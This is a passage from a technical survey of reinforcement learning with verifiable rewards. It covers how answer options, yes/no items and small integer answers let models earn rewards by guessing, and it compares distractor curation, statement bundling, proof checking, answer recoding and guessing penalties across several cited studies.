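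In *FEVO*, the training and test formats differed, which makes the result more interesting. The cleanest comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the same model after reinforcement learning on the converted questions, with no other training in between:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fin CPA (accounting exam questions) | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| CFLUE (Chinese financial tasks) | 78.0% | 82.6% |
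| FIN-EVA (finance) | 74.7% | 85.1% |
| MATH-500 (general mathematics) | 81.0% | 74.8% |
| Average of all seven tests | 74.3% | 77.8% |

Over 38,000 of the CFLUE questions are multiple choice, so practice on open questions seems to have carried over to questions with options. However, Pang and colleagues list CFLUE as both a data source and a test, and don't explain how they kept the two apart. The model also got worse at general mathematics. Without a run on the original options, we can't tell whether conversion helped or whether the same finance questions would have produced the same gains as multiple choice.

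A fair comparison would have to use the same items in both formats. Albalak and colleagues kept only about 40% of their original items, so comparing the kept items with the full original set would mix the effect of format with the effect of selection. The models would also have to be tested in both formats, because a model trained with options gets practice at eliminating them, which can raise its multiple-choice score without improving its ability to solve the problem.

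## Keeping the answer options and making them harder to eliminate

Guo and colleagues keep the question and the right answer unchanged and change only the distractors. They argue against deleting multiple-choice items or rewriting them without their options. An expert who writes a good exam question chooses distractors that match common mistakes, so a model that makes one of those mistakes picks the wrong option and loses the reward. Removing the options discards this information, and the rewriting model may change the question's meaning or invent details.

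Expert-written distractors do seem to mislead models. To train the medical model AlphaMed, Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Distillation*, 2025) had Llama-3.1-8B attempt 10,178 US medical licensing questions from MedQA five times each. It failed all five attempts on 43% of them. Even a model that guessed at random among the four options on every question would fail all five on only 24%. Some answer keys may be wrong, but on many questions the model must favor a particular wrong option, which puts its guess rate on them below 1/4.

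Guo and colleagues give the guess rate as (1−λ)s + λ/n, where s is the model's lean towards the right option and n is the number of options. Adding options shrinks only the random part, λ/n, while better distractors lower s. At λ = 0.5, going from four options to ten lowers the guess rate by 7.5 percentage points, while cutting s from 0.7 to 0.1, as in the earlier example, lowers it by 30. Neither λ nor s has been measured, so this only illustrates why the quality of the distractors might matter more than the number of options.

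### How many options to offer

Guo and colleagues tested how the number of answer options affects training, using 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. They deleted distractors at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight options, which gave five versions including the original. They set aside 1,413 questions for testing and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on each version of the other 8,004. They then tested every trained model on all five versions of the test questions.

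| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Llama, average of 5 tests | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 10-option test | Qwen, average of 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 63.1% | 77.6% | 46.7% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 56.2% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 48.6% | 59.2% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% | 71.2% | 49.7% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 76.8% | 58.2% | 65.9% | 67.7% | 48.4% | 57.2% |
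| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 68.7% | 50.1% | 58.8% |

The chance that a random pick is correct falls from 1/2 to 1/10 down the table, but Qwen's average doesn't improve and Llama's rises by less than 3 points. Matching the test format mattered more. Models trained on two options did best on two-option tests and worst on ten-option tests. With 1,413 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. Training on two options barely changed its ten-option score (62.6% to 62.9%), while training on ten raised it to 67.9%.

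The researchers also sampled responses, had DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the reasoning, and checked its verdicts by hand. Spurious rewards fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. Qwen's average accuracy didn't change, so a large cut in spurious rewards doesn't guarantee a better model.

Some of the mismatch may come from the option letters. After training on two-option questions, both models picked A and B too often on ten-option questions, although Guo and colleagues had spread the right answers evenly from A to J. Labelling the two training options with random letters from A to J might remove this bias, but nobody has tried it.

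If questions have too few options, a model can write more. Guo and colleagues cut the training questions to two options, then had a model add eight new distractors. When Llama wrote its own distractors, its ten-option score rose from 52.4% to 56.1%, still short of the 58.6% it reached with the original ten options. Qwen's rose from 46.7% to 50.7%, about level with its score on the originals. Distractors from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B were no better. If the test format is unknown, training on a mixture of two to ten options is a reasonable default, since it came within half a point of the best single format for both models.

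Most people who use a model don't give it answer options. If performance depends on training in the format of the test, a model meant for open questions should mostly train on open questions. This result therefore supports converting questions to open ones more than keeping the options.

### How tempting the distractors are

To study quality separately from quantity, Guo and colleagues kept just one of the nine distractors for each training question. They sampled eight answers from a model and defined the strength of distractor *j* as

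$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{\text{wrong answers that chose } j}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

with a strength of 0 if the model made no mistakes. They then trained on the strongest distractor, the weakest or a random one, and tested on ten options.

| Distractor kept | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Random | 46.7% | 52.4% |
| Strongest for the model itself | 47.0% | 53.2% |
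| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 51.1% |

Training on the weakest distractors harmed the models. They soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt, which left nothing to learn from those questions, and their responses got shorter. With strong distractors, two-option training remained difficult, even though a random guess was right half the time.

The strongest distractor beat a random one by less than a point, which is within the noise. Eight answers can cover at most eight of the nine distractors and usually cover far fewer, so a random distractor is often one that the model never chose. Training may therefore need only some questions with a tempting wrong option, though Guo and colleagues didn't test what proportion is enough. Replacing the options that no attempt picks is likely to help more than searching for the strongest distractor. The best way to find those options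 is to use the model about to be trained, as in a guess test. Distractors chosen by DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse than random ones.

### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues turned this into a procedure, Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), which changes the distractors and keeps the number of options.

1. The model about to be trained answers the question several times without reasoning. IDC keeps only the distractors that it chose at least once.
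2. In the filling phase, a generator model (Qwen2.5-32B by default) writes new distractors for the empty places. The first model answers again, and IDC keeps the new distractors that attracted at least one answer.
3. Once every place is full, the replacement phase begins. The generator writes a rival to the weakest distractor, and the rival takes its place only if it is stronger.
4. After seven rounds, IDC picks the version with the most working distractors and, among those, the lowest pass rate. If there are still gaps, it fills them with original options.

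One MedQA question describes a man who has a raised oxygen level in his pulmonary artery five days after a heart attack, a sign of a hole between the lower chambers of the heart. The right answer is a harsh murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone. The model had been answering correctly every time. In the first filling round, the generator proposed three other murmurs, and two of them drew wrong answers. It found a third in a later round, then replaced two of the three with stronger ones. (The paper prints the same options for the original question and the final one, presumably by mistake, so the weak originals can't be inspected.)

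The seven rounds took about an hour and a half for 10,000 questions on eight GPUs, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. The rounds are fast because the model answers without reasoning, but a distractor that works on a model answering immediately might not work on one that reasons through the problem.

A new distractor can also be correct. IDC has a model compare each candidate with the right answer and rejects those that mean the same. In 5,000 MedQA questions, it rejected 652 candidates from 222 questions, such as "thiamine" where the answer was "vitamin B1". But the prompt defines two answers as equivalent only if they are identical in meaning, so a right answer at a different level of detail isn't rejected. If the answer is "iron-deficiency anaemia", for example, "microcytic anaemia" isn't identical but also describes the patient correctly. IDC would probably keep it, because a model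 that understands the case will often choose it. It would be safer to ask whether the candidate could also answer the question correctly, as Reflection AI does for its web-search questions.

### How well curated options compare with conversion

Guo and colleagues trained both models on MedQA with the original options, with IDC's options, and in three converted forms. The scores below are averages over five medical tests.

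| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options deleted | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options deleted, and items that need them dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Rewritten as open questions by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| IDC | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The paper's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are over the starting models. IDC's gains are smaller over training on the original options (1.73 and 2.45 points) and over the best conversion (1.73 and 0.99 points). In a separate check of 200 pairs of responses, the rate of spurious rewards fell from 26% to 11%.

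The studies of conversion lacked this comparison, since the first two converted sets come from the same questions as the originals. Conversion made no difference to Qwen's scores and raised Llama's by 1 to 1.5 points. Four of the five tests were multiple choice, which favours models trained with options, so conversion might look better on open questions.

The fifth test, PubMedQA, is the only one that Guo and colleagues treat as short-answer. Llama scored 77.6% on it after IDC, below all three conversions (78.3% to 78.8%) and slightly below the starting model, while Qwen did best with IDC. But PubMedQA asks yes/no questions about medical research, with "maybe" as a third answer, so it barely tests whether a model can produce an answer of its own, and the other four tests don't test this either.

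The evidence that the gain is stable is also weaker than it looks. Over three repeated runs, IDC averaged 42.6% and 51.8%, with a spread of about 0.2 points. The baseline for these repeats should be training on the original options, but its averages of 39.3% and 48.6% match the starting models' scores instead, so the repeats don't show how much the gain over the original options varies. With Qwen2.5-14B, IDC beat the original options by 0.8 to 1.4 points, depending on which model wrote the distractors. On law questions the gain was 2.7 points over three runs, but the test had only about 100 questions.

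### Distractors that give the answer away

A wrong option can be tempting on its own and still help reveal the answer when a model sees all the options together. Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020), in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, found this fault in RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles with eight options. Its designers made every wrong option by changing one feature of the right one. The right option therefore had the most in common with the others, and a model that saw only the options picked it 80.17% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

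Text options have the same weakness. Suppose the right answer is "100 mg twice a day for 7 days" and the distractors are "200 mg twice a day for 7 days", "100 mg once a day for 7 days" and "100 mg twice a day for 14 days". Taking the most common dose, frequency and duration gives the right answer without the question. Benny and colleagues fixed the puzzles by making each new option from a randomly chosen existing one, right or wrong, and checking that it was not also a solution. Accuracy from the options alone fell to 17.24%. In the drug example, the second distractor could be "200 mg once a day for 7 days", made from the first distractor. The two doses would then be equally common, so the most common values would no longer identify the right answer.

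IDC runs a similar risk because its generator sees the right answer and must match its form and style. Model-written distractors can also differ in style from a human-written answer, which Balepur and colleagues suspected was the cause of their HellaSwag result. IDC tests its distractors only on the model before training, but Perez and colleagues found that a fine-tuned guesser recovered almost all the accuracy lost when the options were rewritten. Someone using IDC should therefore train a guesser on the options alone and check whether it beats chance on new questions.

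### AlphaMed and unaltered exam questions

Liu and colleagues trained AlphaMed on medical exam questions with the answer options unchanged. They used 19,178 questions in total, made up of all of MedQA and about 9,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They trained with GRPO for 300 steps, about one pass through the data.

On MedQA's test questions, the 8-billion-parameter version of AlphaMed rose from 58.7% to 76.2%. On MedXpertQA, a harder set that wasn't part of training, it rose from 13.0% to 22.1%, and the 70-billion version rose from 21.3% to 32.6%. The models began to write out numbered steps without examples to copy, whereas in Med-RLVR reasoning got shorter on similar questions. AlphaMed started from larger models already trained to follow instructions, which might explain the difference.

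Guo and colleagues started from the same Llama model as AlphaMed. On MedQA's test, their model reached 62.1% with the original options and 66.1% with IDC, while AlphaMed reached 76.2% with the original options. AlphaMed had more data, but even a pilot run on 1,200 questions gained 15.5 points. The training setup therefore made more difference than the distractors, and better distractors may add less to a run that is already going well.

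Liu and colleagues left one source out of the final mixture, a set of yes/no questions that a program had generated from the abstracts of medical papers. A model trained on 1,200 of them stopped improving after about 20 steps. Doubling the number of questions left average accuracy at about 55.6%, while doubling a sample of MedQA raised it from 59.0% to 59.9%. Adding the yes/no questions to the exam questions lowered average accuracy. Liu and colleagues blame the noisy, uninformative questions, but the format and the source changed together, so we can't tell how much the two-answer format contributed.

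AlphaMed shows that a model can learn a lot from guessable questions. It doesn't show that answer options are better than open questions, because Liu and colleagues didn't train a version without options. They also acknowledge that all six of their tests list the possible answers.

### Options for answers that no program can check

Some material can't provide a verifiable reward without answer options. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) starts from text that RLVR normally can't use, such as mathematical proofs, textbook explanations and code without tests. GPT-5 removes an important passage and writes distractors for it, and the model being trained has to pick the missing passage from nine options. This method produced over 700,000 items.

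They report that about 70% of these items are "effective", meaning that a model gets some of 16 attempts right and others wrong, compared with 25% of an older training set that the model had already practised on heavily. This measure overstates the quality of multiple-choice items because, as with difficulty filters, lucky guesses make unsolvable items look useful. Random picks alone would make about 85% of nine-option items count as effective. Some of the options are also easy to rule out. One chemistry item asks for a missing reaction, and two of the four options that the paper prints have different numbers of hydrogen atoms on each side.

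The training results are better evidence. Qwen3-4B had stopped improving on the older data, and its average score over 15 benchmarks fell by 0.79 points when training continued. When Lu and colleagues added the new items, the average rose by 2.27 points. The benchmarks included mathematics and code, so the gain wasn't confined to choosing among options. Open items stayed in the mixture and may have limited any habit of guessing.

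The most extreme case has only two options, so a random guess is right half the time. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 writing and conversation prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and trained models to pick the better one. The 14-billion-parameter model still scored 3.29 points higher than one trained with a learned reward model, averaged over seven benchmarks of open-ended work. When it trained on these comparisons alone, however, its replies became very short. Adding a small share of ordinary prompts scored by a reward model restored the length. The short replies don't necessarily indicate guessing, since the task asked for only a letter after the thinking.

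### Giving hard problems options for a while

Options can also help when every rollout fails on the open version of an item, because showing a few candidate answers lets some attempts succeed. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) adds options to open problems, then removes them as the model improves.

They began with mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 64 times out of 64. Each problem has four versions, from easiest to hardest:

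- four options
- ten options
- a partly hidden answer, such as "1_ _" for 101
- the original open question

Every problem starts with four options and moves to its next version when at least half the rollouts are right. The model always has to write out the answer, not just its letter, which keeps the task closer to the open question.

Many early rewards come from guesses. Before training, Qwen got 33.8% of the four-option versions right. If a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time, the solve rate is about 12% and two thirds of the rewards are spurious. The promotion rule limits the effect of guessing, because with eight rollouts, random guesses would promote a four-option problem on about 11% of attempts and a ten-option problem on only 0.5%. But a problem the model never learns will mostly stay at four or ten options, where guesses keep earning rewards. A partly hidden answer isn't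 always much harder to guess, since "2_" leaves only ten possible numbers.

| Accuracy | Qwen, before | Qwen, GRPO on open versions | Qwen, Cog-DRIFT | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama, GRPO on open versions | Llama, Cog-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same difficulty | 0% | 6.4% | 10.1% | 0% | 0% | 8.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 51.7% | 3.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 23.6% | 31.8% | 36.0% | 15.3% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
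| Average of six tests | 35.9% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 13.2% | 9.9% | 17.7% |

Training directly on the open versions made both models worse on average, while Cog-DRIFT improved both. But the gains in competition mathematics were uneven. Qwen lost 1.4 points on the 2025 AIME, and Llama's scores barely changed on either year's exam.

The improvement also depended on how the versions were combined. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to the different versions and tested them on olympiad problems, where the model without this fine-tuning scored 15.7%. Training on solutions to the four-option version alone gave 14.8%, the partly hidden version alone gave 16.2%, and the two together gave 18.4%. In reinforcement learning, the score stopped improving after a while with a fixed mixture of all four versions, but kept rising when each problem was moved to a harder version as the model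 learned it.

Before adding options to a hard item, a builder should check its reference answer. If the reference is wrong, the open version usually earns no reward and drops out of training, but the multiple-choice version shows the model the wrong answer and rewards choosing it. Wrong references are common among items that no attempt solves. Of the 8,922 problems that Qwen failed 64 times, only 958 had a reference that agreed with the majority answer from three runs of GPT-5.4. One of the others asks which number has equal square and cube roots, and its reference gives only 0, although 1 also works. Some of the discarded problems were probably sound but too hard for GPT-5.4. Llama still scored 32.2% on MATH-500 after training on the 958, against 24.2% after training on all 8,922.

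Whether answer options are worth the guessing they allow depends mainly on how often the model solves the open version of the problem. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts, 56% of groups of 16 rollouts already contain a correct answer, and adding options would mostly add spurious rewards. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups contain a correct answer, and a signal contaminated by guessing is better than almost none. In that case the options should be temporary, and a builder should remove any problem that stays at the four-option stage for long.

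## Yes/no questions, proofs and small integers

Yes/no questions, proofs and counts that can only be 2 or 3 have no list of options, so better distractors can't make them harder to guess. Some yes/no questions depend on a quantity, and the builder can ask for that instead, as in the earlier comparison of pq with uv. Otherwise, the builder can require several answers at once or check the argument behind the answer.

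### Bundling true and false statements

To make a bundle, a builder writes *n* statements with known truth values, asks for a verdict on each, and gives the reward only if every verdict is right. A model that guesses each verdict independently succeeds with probability (1/2)ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three statements and 6.25% for four. If a model solves a hard item 10% of the time by working through it, and failed work earns nothing, then guessing earns more on average than working when the item has three statements, but less when it has four.

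*DeepTheorem* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns 121,000 olympiad-level theorems into statements to prove or disprove. If a theorem concludes that x > 1, an entailed variant is x > 0, which is also true, and a contradictory variant is x < 1, which is false. In the tests, a theorem counts as solved only if the model gives the right verdict on the original and all its variants. Random guessing would score 17.4%, 11.2% and 15.4% on the three test sets, about what it would score with three independent statements per theorem.

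They didn't use this rule in training. Each statement was a separate item worth 1 or 0, so a blind guess earned the reward half the time. The balance of true and false statements also affects how often guessing works. If a pool holds one original, one entailed and one contradictory version of each theorem, a policy that always answers "proved" is right two thirds of the time.

Reinforcement learning on these rewards still beat fine-tuning the same Qwen2.5 base models on the written proofs. This fits the earlier evidence that models can learn from rewards with many random errors. The comparisons were between training methods and between datasets, so they don't test bundling as a reward.

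A right verdict can also come from a bad proof. Zhang and colleagues print a response from their 7-billion-parameter model that they say they didn't cherry-pick. The problem asks whether applying a polynomial P of degree n > 1 with integer coefficients k times in a row can leave more than n integers unchanged. The model correctly answers no, and they call the disproof clear and correct. But the argument relies on there being at most n integers whose values eventually repeat when P is applied repeatedly. This is false for x² − 1, which has degree 2 but three such integers: −1, 0 and 1. Bundling wouldn't catch the error, because the same faulty argument also gives the right verdict on the original theorem.

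### How variants give each other away

The figure (1/2)ⁿ assumes that the verdict on one statement reveals nothing about the others. This assumption fails for variants of a single theorem, which are logically related by design. The statements x > 1, x > 0 and x < 1 have eight combinations of verdicts, but only four are logically possible, so a model that picks among those four at random gets all three verdicts right 25% of the time. A model that has learned that the builder always starts from a true theorem can get all three right without knowing anything about x. Since x > 0 is a weaker form of x > 1 and not of x < 1, x > 1 must be the original and therefore true.

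A simple formula shows how much this costs. Suppose that with probability *c* all the verdicts follow from a single coin flip, and otherwise they are independent:

$$g = \frac{c}{2} + \frac{1-c}{2^n}$$

| Chance that one guess settles all (*c*) | 3 statements | 5 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 25% |

Adding statements never brings the guess rate below c/2. Enough variants will make Zhang and colleagues' test robust, as they expect, only if the added variants don't just reword the same claim.

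Bundled statements are safer when each one needs separate work. For the polynomial x³ − 3x + 1, a bundle could include the statements that it has three real roots (true), that the squares of its roots add up to 6 (true), that its largest root is above 2 (false) and that one root is rational (false). The number of true statements should vary between bundles. If it were always two out of four, only six combinations would be possible and the guess rate would rise from 6.25% to 16.7%.

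But if the four statements are independent, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time gets all four right only 41% of the time, and a model that settles three and guesses the fourth still has an even chance of the reward. The builder also has to choose between putting the statements in one prompt, where the model can compare them, and using separate prompts, which hide how the statements are related. With separate prompts, a sound proof of one statement may earn nothing because the model got another one wrong.

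### Checking each step of a derivation

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROOF-R1, a method that rewards the derivation as well as the answer. It covers logic problems that give premises, in words and as formulas, and ask which candidate statement follows. The model reasons freely, then writes a list of steps, each with its conclusion, the premises or earlier steps it relies on, and the rule of logic it applies.

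To check a step, a solver takes the formulas the step relies on, adds the negation of its conclusion, and looks for a situation in which all of them are true. If there isn't one, the conclusion follows. For example, if managers have access and Alex isn't a manager, the conclusion that Alex lacks access fails the check, because non-managers might have access too. Later steps can rely only on conclusions that have passed. Other checks test whether the step fits the rule it names and reject steps that merely repeat something.

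PROOF-R1 scores a step 1 if it passes every check, 0.3 if its conclusion follows but another check fails, 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow, and 0 if it is malformed. It keeps a running average for steps that use the same rule, limited to between 0.3 and 0.7, then subtracts that average from the step's score and multiplies the result by three. Finally, it adds the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer, but only to the steps that answer depends on.

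A right answer can therefore earn credit without a verified derivation. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts choose the right candidate and one of them relies on a step that doesn't follow. Its answer advantage is +1.73. If the running average is 0.5, the step check contributes 3 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −1.2, so the invalid step still gains 0.53 before the method's further adjustments. If 4 of the 8 are right, the answer advantage is +1 and the step loses 0.2. The step check therefore offers the least protection on hard items, where most of the rewards come from guesses.

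PRoSFI, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues reimplemented for comparison, ties the reward more closely to the proof. A right answer gets 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails, and a wrong answer in a valid format gets 0.1. On a hard question with four options, a model might produce a full proof one time in ten and otherwise get the answer wrong. Its average reward would be 0.19 for attempting the proof and 0.15 for guessing. If the reward depended on the answer alone, those averages would be 0.10 and 0.25.

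The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the hard problems of ProverQA, the benchmark that supplied the training problems.

| Training reward | Right answers | Steps whose conclusion follows | Steps that fit the rule they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only (GRPO) | 23.5% | 48.9% | 6.0% |
| PRoSFI | 38.6% | 47.8% | 8.3% |
| PROOF-R1 without the step checks | 37.9% | 40.2% | 11.7% |
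| PROOF-R1 with answer credit for every step | 41.4% | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| PROOF-R1 | 44.9% | 58.7% | 19.4% |

PROOF-R1 nearly doubled the accuracy of answer-only training, but this may overstate what the checks add, because answer-only training did worse than fine-tuning on worked proofs, which reached 30.8%. Even with PROOF-R1, fewer than one in five steps in that comparison fitted their rule. Qwen3-8B answered nearly every problem correctly whatever the training, but PROOF-R1 improved its proofs. Across all difficulties, 94.4% of its steps fitted their rule with PROOF-R1, against 82.2% with answer-only training.

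The solver adds little to the training time. With the solver, 100 steps on Qwen2.5 took 2.73 hours instead of 2.64. Preparing the data is the larger burden, because the solver needs every premise as a formula. ProverQA includes the formulas because a theorem prover generated its problems. For an ordinary question, someone has to translate the premises into formulas, and if the translation is wrong, the solver will verify the wrong claim. The training rules also cover only a few kinds of inference, such as deriving B from "A implies B" and A, so the method suits deduction better than subjects such as geometry or medicine.

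### Grading a written proof

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose need a different kind of checker. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 olympiad proof problems, each with its own marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes, which award up to 7 points. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn nothing and caps certain incomplete proofs at 5. During training, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each proof against its scheme.

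Guessing gains little on proof questions because the question already states the conclusion and the points are for the argument. But the grader is a language model, so the policy may learn to write proofs that only look complete. Partial credit can also over-reward weak proofs. If one rollout out of 16 scores 1 point and the others score 0, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would get for a perfect proof.

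Qu and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models they tried as graders couldn't reliably apply every part of a grading scheme, while GPT-OSS-20B did nearly as well as the 120-billion-parameter version. They removed problems that the starting model already solved at least 70% of the time and problems that it never solved. Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of 64 problems, with up to 50,000 tokens per rollout. Sampling used seven nodes and training used another four.

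The finished model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench and 45% on ProofBench, two tests of olympiad proofs, and 57% and 63% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem. Qu and colleagues report that it beat much larger open models. But they had also fine-tuned it on 7,500 proofs from a 685-billion-parameter model, so the scores don't isolate the gain from graded proofs over answer-only rewards. Training with graded proofs makes most sense when the goal is to teach the model to write proofs. It is a lot of work for a builder who only wants to keep a few hundred yes/no items.

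### Making small answers larger

Small integers are easier to repair, because the builder can usually change the question without changing the skill it tests. Capping frequent answers thins these items out, while rewriting keeps them. Take the rank of a matrix, the number of its rows that are independent of one another:

| Version | Question | Reference | Chance of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
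| Before | What is the rank of the matrix with rows (7, 3, 11), (2, 13, 5) and (46, 129, 89)? | 2 | 1/2 |
| After | The matrix has rows (7, 3, 11), (2, 13, 5) and (46, 129, t). For which t is its rank 2? | 89 | 1/200, if the guess is an integer from 0 to 199 |

In the original, rank 1 is impossible because the rows aren't multiples of one another, so only 2 and 3 remain. A policy that has learned that exam matrices often have a hidden dependency will choose 2 and be right more than half the time. In the new version, the determinant is 85t − 7,565, which is zero only at t = 89. The solver uses the same method but has to carry it through to a number. The reference answer is also known to be correct, because the builder made the third row by adding 4 times the first to 9 times the second.

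If the model solves either version 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, its pass rate falls from 55% to 10.5%, and the share of rewards that go to guesses falls from 82% to 4%.

Another way is to ask for the values that produce the number, here the multipliers 4 and 9. A model that guesses two whole numbers from 1 to 10 will get both right one time in 100. Asking for t as well would add no protection, since t = 11 × 4 + 5 × 9 follows from the multipliers. As with bundles, extra parts make guessing harder only if each takes separate work to find.

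Larger parameters often make a count harder to guess. "How many divisors of 60 are perfect squares?" has the answer 2 (the divisors 1 and 4), which is easy to guess. The same question about 2²⁰ × 3¹⁵ × 5⁹ × 7⁶ has the answer 11 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 1,760. A model can no longer list the divisors and must understand how the exponents work. Asking for a formula in n would also enlarge the answer space, but the checker would then have to recognise equivalent expressions. Larger parameters don't help when the answer doesn't grow with the problem. If the entry in row i and column j of a matrix is i + j, the matrix has rank 2 at every size from 2 × 2 upwards, so the rank of a 50 × 50 version is no harder to guess.

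### Answers converted to integers

The circle problem comes from *DAPO*, which converted answers to integers to make checking reliable, not to prevent guessing. A language model identified the form of the answer, rewrote the question, solved the new version and gave the integer. For example, an answer of the form (a + √b)/c became a + b + c. *DAPO* doesn't report how guessable the resulting 17,000 problems are.

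Converting answers to integers makes multiple-choice and yes/no questions harder to guess, but it tends to make questions whose answers were expressions easier to guess, because different expressions can convert to the same integer. One *DAPO* problem asks for the volume of a tetrahedron "in the form k/m" and then for k + m. The volume is 3/4, so the reference answer is 7. But 1/6, 2/5, 4/3, 5/2 and 6/1 also give 7, and 7 is a likely guess anyway.

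Whether the conversion is worthwhile depends on how many right answers the parser would otherwise reject. In the circle problem, it raised the chance of guessing the answer from 3% to 14% for a response that had found only the centre. Under the earlier formula for random reward errors, the conversion strengthens the signal from such responses only if the expression checker would have rejected more than 11% of right answers.

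A better code avoids most of this trade-off. The circle's answer has the form k − √N, so the question can ask for 1,000k + N, which is 11,072 here. Each of the 36 radii in the example has a different N, so the chance of guessing the answer from the centre alone returns to 3%. The new code also helps a model that leaves the radius as √72. That model lost its reward under the original conversion, but now 72 is the N it needs. A weak model may fail to follow the extra instruction, so a builder should check a sample of rejected rollouts before converting a whole pool.

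## Scoring rules that make guessing unprofitable

Some items keep a high guess rate however a builder changes their wording or options. Exam boards often handle this problem by deducting points for wrong answers but not for blanks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) gives India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. This method can work in RLVR only if the model may also leave a question blank.

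### The correction for guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *t*. A blind guess among *n* options has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{n} - \frac{n-1}{n}\,t$$

If a correct answer earns one point, a random guess among n options has an expected score of zero when the penalty t for a wrong answer is 1/(n−1), the standard correction for guessing. That penalty is a full point on a yes/no question, 1/3 with four options and 1/9 with ten.

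A candidate who can rule out some options still gains by guessing. If *m* of the *n* options remain, the expected score is (n−m)/(m(n−1)). With four options, that is 1/9 of a point after ruling out one and 1/3 after ruling out two. Examiners can defend this because elimination usually takes some knowledge, but in a training set with weak distractors it may take very little. In the multiple-choice version of the circle problem, a model that has found only the centre can eliminate all three wrong options, so it avoids the penalty.

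### Why a penalty alone changes nothing

If the model always answers, changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1 and −t turns each reward *r* into (1+t)r − t. The group's mean changes in the same way, and its standard deviation is multiplied by 1+t. The new GRPO advantage is therefore

$$\frac{(1+t)\,r_i - t - \left[(1+t)\,\mathrm{mean}(r) - t\right]}{(1+t)\,\mathrm{std}(r)} = A_i$$

An algorithm that doesn't normalise rewards would gain little from the penalty either. The penalty multiplies the gap between working and guessing by 1+t, so it never changes the gap's sign. For the hard four-option item with a gap of −0.15, a penalty of 1/3 widens the gap to −0.20, because working incurs the penalty more often than guessing does.

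Cai and colleagues had to avoid this cancellation when they designed a correction for unreliable checkers. One version replaces the observed reward r with (r − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). If blind guessing is the only source of error, ρ₀ is 1/n and ρ₁ is 0, so a wrong answer scores −1/(n−1), the same as the exam penalty. They use the corrected values directly in the update because normalising them would undo the correction.

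A test of the correction on a small mathematics model used a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. The average score was 31.2% with the correction and 17.6% without it. The test mixed both kinds of error, so it doesn't show that the exam penalty discourages guessing.

### Scoring "I don't know" as zero

A penalty can change the model's behaviour once there is a third outcome. If abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile when g − (1−g)t is positive, which means

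$$g > \frac{t}{1+t}$$

| Penalty (*t*) | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Blind guess, 2 options | Blind guess, 4 options | Blind guess, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| 1/9 | 10% | +0.44 | +0.17 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 25% | +0.33 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.00 | −2.00 | −2.60 |

The top row is ordinary RLVR, in which abstaining is never the best choice. A penalty of 1/3 gives a blind guess among four options an expected reward of zero, but a model that has narrowed them to two still gains by guessing. A penalty of 1 removes that gain, however many options there were originally.

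Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the prompt, such as by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. They give the penalty for a wrong answer at 75% as 2, but their formula makes it 3. They say that when the threshold is hidden, no single model can be best at every level of risk. Stating it would also let a builder use different penalties for yes/no and ten-option items in one pool.

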